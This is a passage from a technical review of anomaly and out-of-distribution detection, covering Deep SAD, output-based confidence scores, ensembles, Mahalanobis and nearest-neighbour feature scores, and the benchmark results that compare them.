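(1/(n + m)) Σ ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (‖φ(x̃_j) − c‖²)^ỹ_j

The label ỹ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for an anomaly, and η sets the weight of the labelled examples. For a labelled anomaly, the exponent of −1 inverts the squared distance, so the closer the anomaly is to the centre, the larger its loss term.

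| Distance from the centre | Cost of an unlabelled or normal input | Cost of a labelled anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 |

The loss depends on distance but not on direction, so the labelled anomalies do not have to end up near one another. The team also tried subtracting the squared distance for anomalies, but that loss has no lower limit and training diverged. With the inverse of the squared distance, moving an anomaly from a distance of 2 to 10 reduces the loss by only 0.24.

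Deep SAD still has no term that pushes unfamiliar anomalies away from the centre, because its loss, like cross-entropy, depends only on the outputs for training inputs. The loss imposes the concentration assumption on those outputs. A new kind of anomaly gets a high score only if the features that make it unusual also affect φ(x).

### The 2019 experiment

The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. Each run treated one class as normal and used its training images as unlabelled data. The labelled data were anomalies from one of the other nine classes. The test set included all nine, so eight kinds of anomaly appeared only in testing. With ten choices of normal class and nine of labelled anomaly class, each setting had 90 runs. On CIFAR-10, labelled anomalies making up 1% of the training data amount to about 50 images, and 20% is 1,250.

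The comparison included a supervised classifier trained with cross-entropy to separate the labelled anomalies from the unlabelled images, which were treated as normal. The next table gives the average AUROC as a percentage, where random guessing scores 50.

| Dataset | Method | 1% labelled | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Generative model | 89.9 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| MNIST | Supervised classifier | 92.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
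| MNIST | Deep SAD | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Generative model | 65.1 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Supervised classifier | 74.4 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep SAD | 90.0 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative model | 49.7 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised classifier | 55.6 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD | 72.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 81.9 |

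Deep SAD did best of the three in every setting. On CIFAR-10, its lead over the supervised classifier shrank from 17 points to 1.4 as the number of labels grew. Labels helped Deep SAD most on that dataset, where Deep SVDD scored 60.9 without any. On Fashion-MNIST, Deep SVDD scored 89.2. A one-class SVM, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, scored 92.8 there without labels, which is higher than any of Deep SAD's results on that dataset, although its settings were chosen using a tenth of the test set.

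Two further tests kept the labelled share at 5%. One polluted the supposedly normal training data with unlabelled anomalies from all nine classes. The other kept this pollution at 10% and drew the labelled anomalies from more classes.

| Dataset | Method | No pollution | 20% pollution | 1 known anomaly class | 5 known anomaly classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Generative model | 92.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 | 96.7 |
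| MNIST | Supervised classifier | 94.5 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | Deep SAD | 96.7 | 86.6 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Generative model | 71.4 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 79.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Supervised classifier | 76.8 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 75.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep SAD | 90.5 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative model | 50.8 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised classifier | 63.5 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
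| CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD | 77.9 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 80.4 |

Pollution hurt Deep SAD and the supervised classifier more than the generative model, probably because the first two treat all unlabelled images as normal, while the generative model infers their class. At 20% pollution on MNIST, the generative model slightly outperformed Deep SAD. More varied labelled anomalies helped all three methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they helped only Deep SAD.

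### Other explanations for the results

The team says the generative model does poorly because it overfits to the anomalies in its training data, as the supervised classifier does. In the extreme case, such a detector would recognise the known anomaly classes perfectly and perform at chance on the rest. With one known class out of nine, its AUROC would be 1/9 · 100 + 8/9 · 50 = 55.6, and with five it would be 77.8.

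The supervised classifier scored exactly 55.6 on CIFAR-10 with 1% labels, which fits the explanation. But the generative model's results in the same setting don't fit, because it scored 50.0 with five known anomaly classes and so apparently failed to recognise even those.

The MNIST results also contradict the explanation. To reach 92.2 with one known anomaly class, the generative model must have averaged at least 91 on the eight unknown classes. By the same reasoning, the supervised classifier must have averaged at least 78 on the unknown classes of CIFAR-10 with 20% labels. Both classifiers therefore detected many anomalies of kinds absent from their training data.

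The generative model may instead have failed on CIFAR-10 because it had no labelled normal images. The supervised classifier treated all unlabelled images as normal, but the generative model had to learn the normal class without labels. *Semi-unsupervised Learning of Human Activity using Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes how models of this type can stop using the class variable when some classes have no labels, and then behave much like a model without one. The class probability would then carry almost no information, which fits scores that stay so close to 50. This explanation does not account for the same model working on MNIST, unless the simpler images made the normal class easier to learn.

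Deep SAD also started from a pretrained autoencoder, while the other two methods started from random weights, so some of its lead may come from better features rather than from its loss. The M1+M2 version of the generative model does learn features without labels, but as part of its own training.

The results for SSAD, an older method in the comparison, are some evidence that the loss matters too. SSAD also looks for a compact description of the normal data that excludes the labelled anomalies, but it can work directly on pixels, without a neural network or pretraining. With 5% labels on clean CIFAR-10 data, it scored 71.5 in one of the paper's tables and 73.8 in another, both well above the supervised classifier's 63.5. However, the team chose SSAD's settings using test data, an advantage the one-class SVM also had.

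An experiment to isolate the cluster assumption as the cause would have to use the same network, pretraining and labelled data for every method and change only the loss. It would also have to report results for known and unknown anomaly classes separately, because if the argument is right, classifiers should do worse mainly on the unknown ones. The 2019 paper reports only averages over all nine anomaly classes.

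Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023) made a comparison closer to this in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*. They trained a classifier with the same network architecture as Deep SAD, but estimated the loss on normal images by subtraction instead of treating all unlabelled images as normal. Suppose that labelling every unlabelled image "normal" gives an average loss of 0.5, that 20% of the images are anomalies, and that the average loss on those anomalies is 1.5. The anomalies then contribute 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.3 to the overall average, and the normal images contribute the remaining 0.2.

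On CIFAR-10, this classifier performed about as well as Deep SAD when 1% of the data were anomalies, and clearly better when the share was higher. Deep SAD did better on MNIST, but the classifier caught up as labels or anomalies increased. The classification loss alone therefore does not explain the failure in 2019. However, this test was easier than one with one known class and eight new ones, because its labelled data included normal images and anomalies from several classes.

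### Bias from labelled anomalies

Training Deep SAD on some kinds of anomaly can also make it worse at detecting others. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared it with Deep SVDD, which uses no labelled anomalies. For each kind of anomaly, they measured recall, the share of anomalies a detector catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

In one test on Fashion-MNIST, tops were the normal class and the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look similar to tops. Training on shirts greatly improved recall for pullovers and other similar clothes, but recall for dissimilar classes, such as boots, stayed about the same or fell considerably. The effect was larger on a set of radio signals, where the anomalies are kinds of unauthorised transmission. Labelled examples of one kind raised recall for it and a closely related kind from almost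 zero to over 93%, but recall for two other kinds fell by more than 50%.

The damage was much smaller when the labelled anomalies looked very different from the normal data. When sneakers were the labelled anomalies, recall for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags rose to at least 80% and changed little for the other classes. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes to the scoring function. Training on shirts and sneakers together helped with most classes, but recall for trousers still fell.

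Similar patterns appeared with four other detectors, one based on distance from a centre and three on reconstruction error. Bias towards known anomalies therefore also occurs in models that don't treat anomalies as a cluster. Averaging results over anomaly classes can hide this bias, since a gain on pullovers may cancel a loss on boots.

A developer can measure the change in recall on validation data, but only for kinds of anomaly that the data contain. Even for those, Ye and colleagues show that the number of examples required grows with the inverse square of both the permitted error and the share of anomalies. If anomalies make up 1% of the data instead of 2%, the developer needs about four times as many examples for the same permitted error.

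Lau and colleagues propose adding artificial anomalies, spread uniformly over the input space, to the known ones. In the example with normal inputs around −2 and known anomalies around +2, if half of the training anomalies come from a uniform distribution between −20 and 20, the best classifier's probability of "anomalous" at x = −10 rises from almost zero to almost one. At x = −2, the centre of the normal data, the probability is only 3%. If all the anomalies were artificial, the classifier would learn where the density of normal data exceeds a threshold. The method therefore combines the concentration assumption with knowledge of particular anomalies.

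The artificial anomalies also make the classifier easier to learn. If normal data and known anomalies occupy neighbouring regions without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from 1 to −1 at the border, and a continuous function such as a neural network cannot match it closely everywhere. Lau and colleagues prove that adding uniform anomalies removes the jump when the densities are smooth. They report improvements on five datasets, for both known and unknown anomalies. But for photographs, nearly all uniform samples look like static, so very few resemble the anomalies a detector is likely to encounter.

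Factory inspection involves the same trade-off between detecting known and unknown defects. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) describes DRA, a method with separate outputs for the two, which creates examples of unknown defects by pasting altered patches into images. According to the survey, most methods that use a few labelled defects extend detectors that need none, to improve detection of known defects without losing the ability to find new ones.

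### Larger comparisons

*ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022) tested 30 methods on 57 datasets. Most of the datasets were tables of measurements, but some contained images or text that a pretrained network had converted to features. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for semi-supervised detectors and 60.8% for supervised classifiers. With 5% labelled, the medians were 81.0% and 72.7%. Most of the semi-supervised detectors needed 1% of the anomalies labelled to beat the best method without labels, while most classifiers needed 10%.

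These results show that a few labels can be useful, but the labelled anomalies were a random sample of those in each dataset. Unlike the 2019 experiment, the test therefore did not systematically include kinds of anomaly that had no labelled examples.

Han and colleagues also created artificial anomalies to find out when labels help. Clustered anomalies grouped together away from the normal data. Global anomalies were spread uniformly over a range slightly wider than that of the normal data. Local anomalies differed from the data points near them. Dependency anomalies had ordinary values for each measurement but broke the usual relations between them, like a very tall person with a very low weight.

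Methods that used labels beat the best method without labels only on clustered anomalies. On the other three types, most of them did worse, including the semi-supervised detectors. This is good evidence for the premise of the 2019 argument, since a few labelled examples can represent a cluster but not a scattered set. It is weaker evidence that the problem is specific to classifiers. The comparison also favours the methods without labels, because a user would have to know the type of anomaly in advance to choose the best of them.

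*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 36 methods and more than 700,000 experiments. The next table gives average precision for two specialised detectors and CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier that combines many decision trees. One of the detectors, DevNet, trains a network to give labelled anomalies scores far above a reference distribution for normal inputs. The percentages are the share of anomalies that were labelled.

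| Method | Tables, 1% | Tables, 10% | Tables, 100% | Images, 1% | Images, 10% | Images, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.666 | 0.722 | 0.459 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| Deep SAD | 0.379 | 0.568 | 0.813 | 0.268 | 0.474 | 0.826 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.883 | 0.448 | 0.635 | 0.802 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors are best only when labels are extremely scarce. Their results on tabular data support this, since CatBoost ranks first when 10% or more of the labels are available. Their results on images do not, because specialised detectors take the top four places at 10%, 50% and 100%.

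Deep SAD did badly on images with few labels, unlike in 2019, when it was the only method with pretraining. Here all methods used the same features for each type of data, which removed that advantage. This fits the suspicion that pretraining contributed to its 2019 lead, but the datasets and metric also differ.

Results for individual methods have not always carried over to larger tests. *RoSAS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mixes labelled and unlabelled examples and trains the detector to predict an intermediate anomaly score for each mixture, which is meant to make it less sensitive to anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data. It beat earlier detectors by 20% to 30% in average precision on 11 datasets. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, its average precision on tabular data with 1% labels was 0.378, almost the same as Deep SAD's and far below DevNet's. It overtook DevNet only when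 at least half of the anomalies had labels.

When Yao and colleagues tested out-of-distribution anomalies, general classifiers and foundation models for tables (networks pretrained to make predictions from many kinds of table) again outperformed the specialised detectors. This is hard to reconcile with the view that classifiers fail on new anomalies because of their training objective. The features, the pretraining and the variety of labelled anomalies seem to matter at least as much, and classifiers can do well when trained on sufficiently diverse outliers.

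## Anomaly scores computed from a classifier's outputs

Most classifiers have no class for anomalies, but a developer can compute an anomaly score from the outputs for the known classes. This requires no retraining or examples of anomalies, so such scores are the usual starting point for OOD detection. Cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee that these scores will detect anomalies, but they usually do so better than chance.

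### Four scores

Write ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K for the logits and p₁, …, p_K for the class probabilities. In each of the following scores, a higher value means a more anomalous input:

- maximum softmax probability, 1 − max p_k, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline
- entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k
- maximum logit, −max ℓ_k
- energy, −ln Σ exp(ℓ_k), the negative of the log-sum-exp

The scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier for huskies, malamutes and teapots gives photograph A the logits 10, 9.5 and 0, and photograph B the logits 4, 0 and 0.

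| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.38 | 0.04 | A |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 0.18 | A |
| Maximum logit | −10 | −4 | B |
| Energy | −10.5 | −4.0 | B |

If A is a sled dog of uncertain breed and B is an unfamiliar object that looks slightly like a husky, the last two scores are right. But the logits could be the same if A were a wolf, which looks like both breeds, and B were a husky in fog, and then the first two scores would be right.

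With two classes, the maximum softmax probability and the entropy always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes the rankings can differ, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a score equivalent to entropy gave very similar results to the maximum softmax probability. The maximum logit and the energy are also close, because the log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most ln K, where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, ln K is 6.9.

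The two pairs are linked by an identity that Liu and colleagues use to argue for the energy score:

ln max p_k = max ℓ_k − ln Σ exp(ℓ_k)

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for normal inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the difference between normal and OOD inputs. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have largest probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but log-sum-exps of 11.2 and 7.1. This extra information isn't guaranteed to be useful, since adding the same amount to all of an input's logits doesn't change the loss.

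*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as an anomaly score for classifiers with many similar classes. If the classes include many breeds of dog, for example, the classifier often divides its probability among several of them, so the softmax score flags ordinary dogs as anomalies. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores had average AUROCs of 90.1% and 90.2%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs. On photographs of new kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

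The energy score's advantage also depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets, and the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose by only one point on average, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on two of the six datasets.

### Missing familiar features

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier of handwritten digits was on average 91% confident when its input was random noise. The softmax score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. A detector needs only this difference in confidence, which can be small when the two kinds of input are similar. For a program that tags parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for detecting words from weblogs was 61%.

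According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the logits of OOD images tend to be flatter, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that output scores work because they detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

For example, suppose the logit for "cat" is the sum of three features, for whiskers, pointed ears and fur, each with a weight of 2. A cat that activates each feature at 2 gets a logit of 12, while an airplane that activates each at 0.5 gets 3. The airplane's logit is unusually low because the airplane lacks cat features. Its wings don't affect the logit, because telling cats from dogs doesn't require a feature that responds to wings. This fits the findings of Pearce, Kang and their colleagues that unfamiliar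 images tend to produce weaker features.

Dietterich and Guyer also found that images from new classes activated fewer features than images from known ones. If the scores depend on familiar features, hiding those features should make a known object look new. They tested this prediction, among others, by blurring the known objects but not the new ones in a set of everyday photographs. The AUROC for telling new objects from known ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance.

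They also predicted that training on additional classes would help, because the network would learn more informative features. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.757. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised the AUROC to 0.886, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the blurring test, because some benefit from training on nine times as many classes would be expected under most explanations.

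Another prediction was that the maximum logit would beat a standard distance between hidden features, because the logit for each class uses only the features relevant to that class. It did by a wide margin in their experiments, but newer versions of the distance now beat it on several benchmarks, so the choice between outputs and features is less clear than the hypothesis suggested.

If the hypothesis is correct, a detector will accept a photograph that shows both a cat and an unknown object, because the cat activates all its usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. The detector can also miss a new class that shares most of its features with a known class. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap" because a classifier tends to assign such inputs to the known class with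 high confidence.

### Uncertainty about the label and about membership

Dietterich lists four situations in which a classifier may be unreliable: the input is ambiguous, the training labels near it are noisy, there are few training examples near it, or its class was absent from training. The first two make the label uncertain even when the input is normal. Only the last means the input belongs to no known class.

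An anomaly score computed from a classifier's outputs treats uncertainty about an input's label as evidence that the input is out of distribution. Some out-of-distribution inputs do have uncertain labels. *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2020) gives the example of a liger, the offspring of a lion and a tiger, for which a classifier of lions and tigers should give each class a probability of one half. But this uncertainty is often misleading. The classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a tiger, even though tigers are one of its classes, and it may confidently call an airplane a lion.

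Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error with classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs have more than one valid label. A picture of a desk may also show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes. They used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. The output scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The images with several labels were normal by any definition, but the classifiers' outputs did not clearly favor one label.

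The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Classifiers were about as confident on these pictures as on normal images, so detection was close to chance.

Li and colleagues then tested 14 models on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. The average FPR@95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and over 60% for the other three scores. A detector that ignored its input would accept 95% of OOD images, so the scores were informative, but detectors using them accepted most of the OOD images. The largest model, pretrained on images from across the internet, accepted 45% to 56% of ImageNet-OOD, depending on the score.

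They also tested a language model that classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own test set. At the usual threshold it accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, the figure is 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

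The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data. It differs mainly in subject and style, so a good classifier should often be confident in its answers. QNLI is a different task, which makes it the better example of a failure to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles

A single network's class probabilities can't separate doubt about the label from doubt about membership, but the predictions of several networks might. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction is an average over that distribution. In both cases, the entropy of the average prediction has two parts:

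entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are correct. (Formally, the disagreement is the mutual information between the class and the weights.)

Suppose two networks both give a blurred photograph 50% for "cat" and 50% for "dog". The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. For an airplane, one network gives "cat" 99% and the other gives "dog" 99%. The average prediction is still 50% each, but the individual entropies are 0.06, so the disagreement is about 0.64. A detector that uses disagreement as its score would accept the blurred photograph and reject the airplane.

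Li and colleagues object that disagreement between networks shrinks as normal data accumulate, even though OOD inputs still exist. The best reply is that developers never have unlimited data, and that networks that agree on every normal photograph could still disagree about an airplane. Li and colleagues' experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks doesn't rule out such disagreement, because it kept the features fixed and estimated uncertainty only in the final layer. That layer has relatively few weights, so its uncertainty shrinks quickly with more data.

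But the reply doesn't show that networks will disagree about a particular airplane. If every network in an ensemble has learned features for whiskers and ears but none for wings, they may all respond to the airplane in the same way. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty on top of features that measure familiarity, and they suggest that ensembles should explore different features, not just different weights for the same ones. Li and colleagues show that disagreement and membership are different quantities. Experiments are needed to determine how well one predicts the other with realistic amounts of data, and theirs covers only a simple case.

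### How benchmarks flatter the scores

When the normal and anomalous images come from different datasets, a detector can succeed without recognising what the images depict. Ahmed and Courville showed this with a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, a model with no information about shapes or objects. Its average precision was above 99% on three of five standard tests and 97% on a fourth.

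It reached only 58% on the fifth test, which used cropped pictures of scenes. Many of those pictures were patches of nearly uniform colour, to which the model assigned high probability. A score based on just the number of edges in an image reached about 87.5%.

They then removed these differences by training classifiers on nine CIFAR-10 classes and testing them on all ten, with each class held out in turn. The pixel model's average precision fell to 11%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, while the maximum softmax probability reached 35%. The softmax score therefore detected something about the images' content, but a user would still have to check many false alarms.

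Results varied widely between classes. Average precision was 49% when deer were the unknown class but 14% when cars were, probably because trucks were among the known classes. The task was harder still with closely related classes from ImageNet. In a test with six kinds of spider, the average was 21%, compared with 17% for chance.

The pixel model's success shows that some benchmarks are easy to pass without recognising objects, but not that classifiers pass them in the same way. Better evidence would come from testing one classifier on new classes with and without the differences in image quality.

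Better accuracy on known classes didn't always improve anomaly detection in the held-out tests. Masking part of each training image raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% but slightly lowered average precision. Training the network to also recognise how far an image had been rotated raised accuracy to 96.8% and average precision to 40%. Ahmed and Courville think this is because judging rotation requires features that describe whole objects.

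Another problem is fitting a detector to examples from the OOD dataset used for testing. Researchers normally hold back some of the images, but the detector can still learn to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held back whole datasets instead. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, a linear detector fitted to hidden features had an AUROC of 94.5% in the usual test and 74.7% on datasets it had not been fitted to. A score that required no fitting reached 80.8%.

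Most output scores have little or nothing to fit, so they are less prone to this problem. Lee and Kang found no inflation when researchers chose a single constant on the separate validation dataset that OpenOOD provides. Their result is a reason for caution about complex detectors that combine many scores or features.

Benchmark errors can also make detectors look worse than they are. Some OOD datasets contain images of known classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is penalized. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 popular OOD datasets with smaller, manually cleaned samples of each. For one strong classifier, the average of the best FPR@95 figures fell from 22.6% on the original datasets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On a set of photographs of places, the figure fell from 25.3% to 9.2%.

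### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

*AOE* (2026) reports small-image results for the maximum softmax probability on the current version of OpenOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was 88.0% on near-OOD tests and 90.7% on far-OOD tests. With CIFAR-100, it was 80.3% on near-OOD tests and 77.8% on far-OOD tests, so tests labelled "far" are not always easier. The FPR@95 for CIFAR-100 was between 54% and 59% on both kinds of test.

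Results on ImageNet are much better with larger classifiers. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The next table gives the lowest FPR@95 any detector achieved with ResNet-50, a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and with EVA02-L, a larger network with much more pretraining.

| OOD dataset | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 31.4% | 1.2% |
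| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best detector for each dataset, which a user couldn't identify in advance. Pretraining also makes some of the comparisons easier. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset that ImageNet-OOD draws its images from, so it had already seen the classes in that test. Li and colleagues saw a jump in AUROC for other models with the same pretraining, even when their accuracy on ImageNet-1k barely changed.

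The last dataset in the table is the hardest. It consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that were mislabelled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Because the images come from the same source as the normal data, a detector can't rely on differences between datasets. But people had already mistaken each of these images for a known class, so a typical unfamiliar photograph should be easier to detect.

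The output scores accepted most of these images with every classifier the team tested. The table below gives the FPR@95 for four of the eight.

| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy | Best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 87.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 73.1% | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 71.6% | 70.8% | 64.4% |

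The energy score does better than the maximum softmax probability for the three newer classifiers but worse for ResNet-50. The ranking also depends on the measure. With EVA02-L, energy had a better (lower) FPR@95 but a worse (lower) AUROC, 68.9% compared with 74.4% for the maximum softmax probability. None of the five detectors that use only the outputs had the lowest FPR@95 for EVA02-L on any of the study's 15 OOD datasets. The detectors with the lowest rates used hidden features, alone or with the outputs.

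With vision-language models, which match images to written class names, a developer can also add names of classes that are not in the task and reject an image that matches one of those better. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list similar classes for each ImageNet class, which reduced the FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k to 51%, the best result in their study. With the true names of the unknown classes, it was 6%. The models' features therefore contain enough information to separate most of these images, but a developer would have to know the names of the unknown classes in advance to use it.

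Another method that uses additional names has a similar gap between easy and difficult tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the normal dataset, the FPR@95 was 0.01% on handwritten digits and 60.1% on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet as the normal dataset, it was 60.9% on NINCO.

Detectors that perform well on natural photographs may also perform poorly on other kinds of image. In *SABRE* (2026), the AUROC of a softmax score was 87.9% on photographs of plants and animals but 29.9% on images of human tissue. The energy score's AUROC fell to 43.6% on the tissue images. Both tissue results are below chance, meaning that the detectors tended to rank normal tissue as more anomalous than outliers. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors for vision-language models and found that the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings.

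## Anomaly scores computed from hidden features

A network's final layer reduces hundreds of hidden features to one logit per class, so a score computed from the features can be based on more information than one computed from the outputs. If inputs unlike the training data land far from it in feature space, that distance can serve as an anomaly score.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) give a reason to expect class training to help. A network trained to distinguish animal species should learn features that respond to head shape and skin texture and ignore lighting and camera angle. Distances between these features then reflect differences between animals rather than between photographs. To test a version of this idea, they grouped unlabelled images into clusters and trained a pretrained network to predict each image's cluster. Before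 this training, the nearest neighbours of an unfamiliar image came from many normal classes. Afterwards, they tended to come from a single class and were less similar to the image, so the image was easier to detect.

### Two distance scores

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features z are from the nearest class mean, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction:

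M(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of the training features of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around their class means. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each feature's squared difference from the class mean by that feature's variance and adds up the results.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to the features of the closest training example, or in some versions the 50th closest. It needs no class labels and makes few assumptions about the shape of the data.

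Suppose a network has two hidden features and its "cat" class has eight training images. Four ginger cats have the features (−2.5, 0), (−2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0). Four black cats have the mirror-image features (1.5, 0), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5) and (2.5, 0). The class mean is (0, 0), and the variances of the two features are 4.125 and 0.125.

| Features of a new input | Distance from the class mean | Mahalanobis score | Nearest-neighbour score |
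|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

The Mahalanobis score is highest for the last input because the cats hardly vary in the second feature. But it rates (0, 0) as completely normal, although that point lies in the gap between the two groups of cats. The nearest-neighbour score rises in the gap, but it weights all directions equally, so it is lower for the last input than for (4, 0). Cohen and colleagues prefer nearest neighbours when class labels are unreliable, since wrong labels distort the means and covariances.

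### What class training leaves out

Neither score can detect a difference that the features do not contain. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses the term feature collapse for a network that maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs. In one example, a network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. It mapped the plane onto a single line, where a point from an unrelated part of the plane fell on top of one of the classes.

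This is a natural result of learning only what separates the classes. Every image in a set of tissue slides is a slide, so knowing that an image is a slide never helps to predict the type of tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn this into a theorem. They divide an input into class features x_y and domain features x_d, which identify the general kind of image and are independent of the class features. They then consider a representation z that minimises

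I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping information about the input and the second rewards predicting the class. If z still contains everything needed to predict the class, they prove that the minimum has I(x_d; z) = 0, so the domain features are gone.

Cross-entropy has no term that penalises information about the input, so real training need not reach this minimum. The theorem's measure of information also covers only training inputs, so a network could ignore every difference among slides and still respond unusually to a handwritten digit.

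The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. The team used datasets that each cover one kind of image, such as satellite photographs, playing cards or leaf diseases, and held back a third of the classes as OOD inputs. Others came from unrelated datasets. The next table gives the average FPR@95 on ten datasets for DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on a wide range of images, before and after fine-tuning it to classify the images in each dataset.

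| Score | Features | New classes of the same kind of image | Other kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Fine-tuned | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Nearest neighbour in two stages | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 65.2% | 3.2% |

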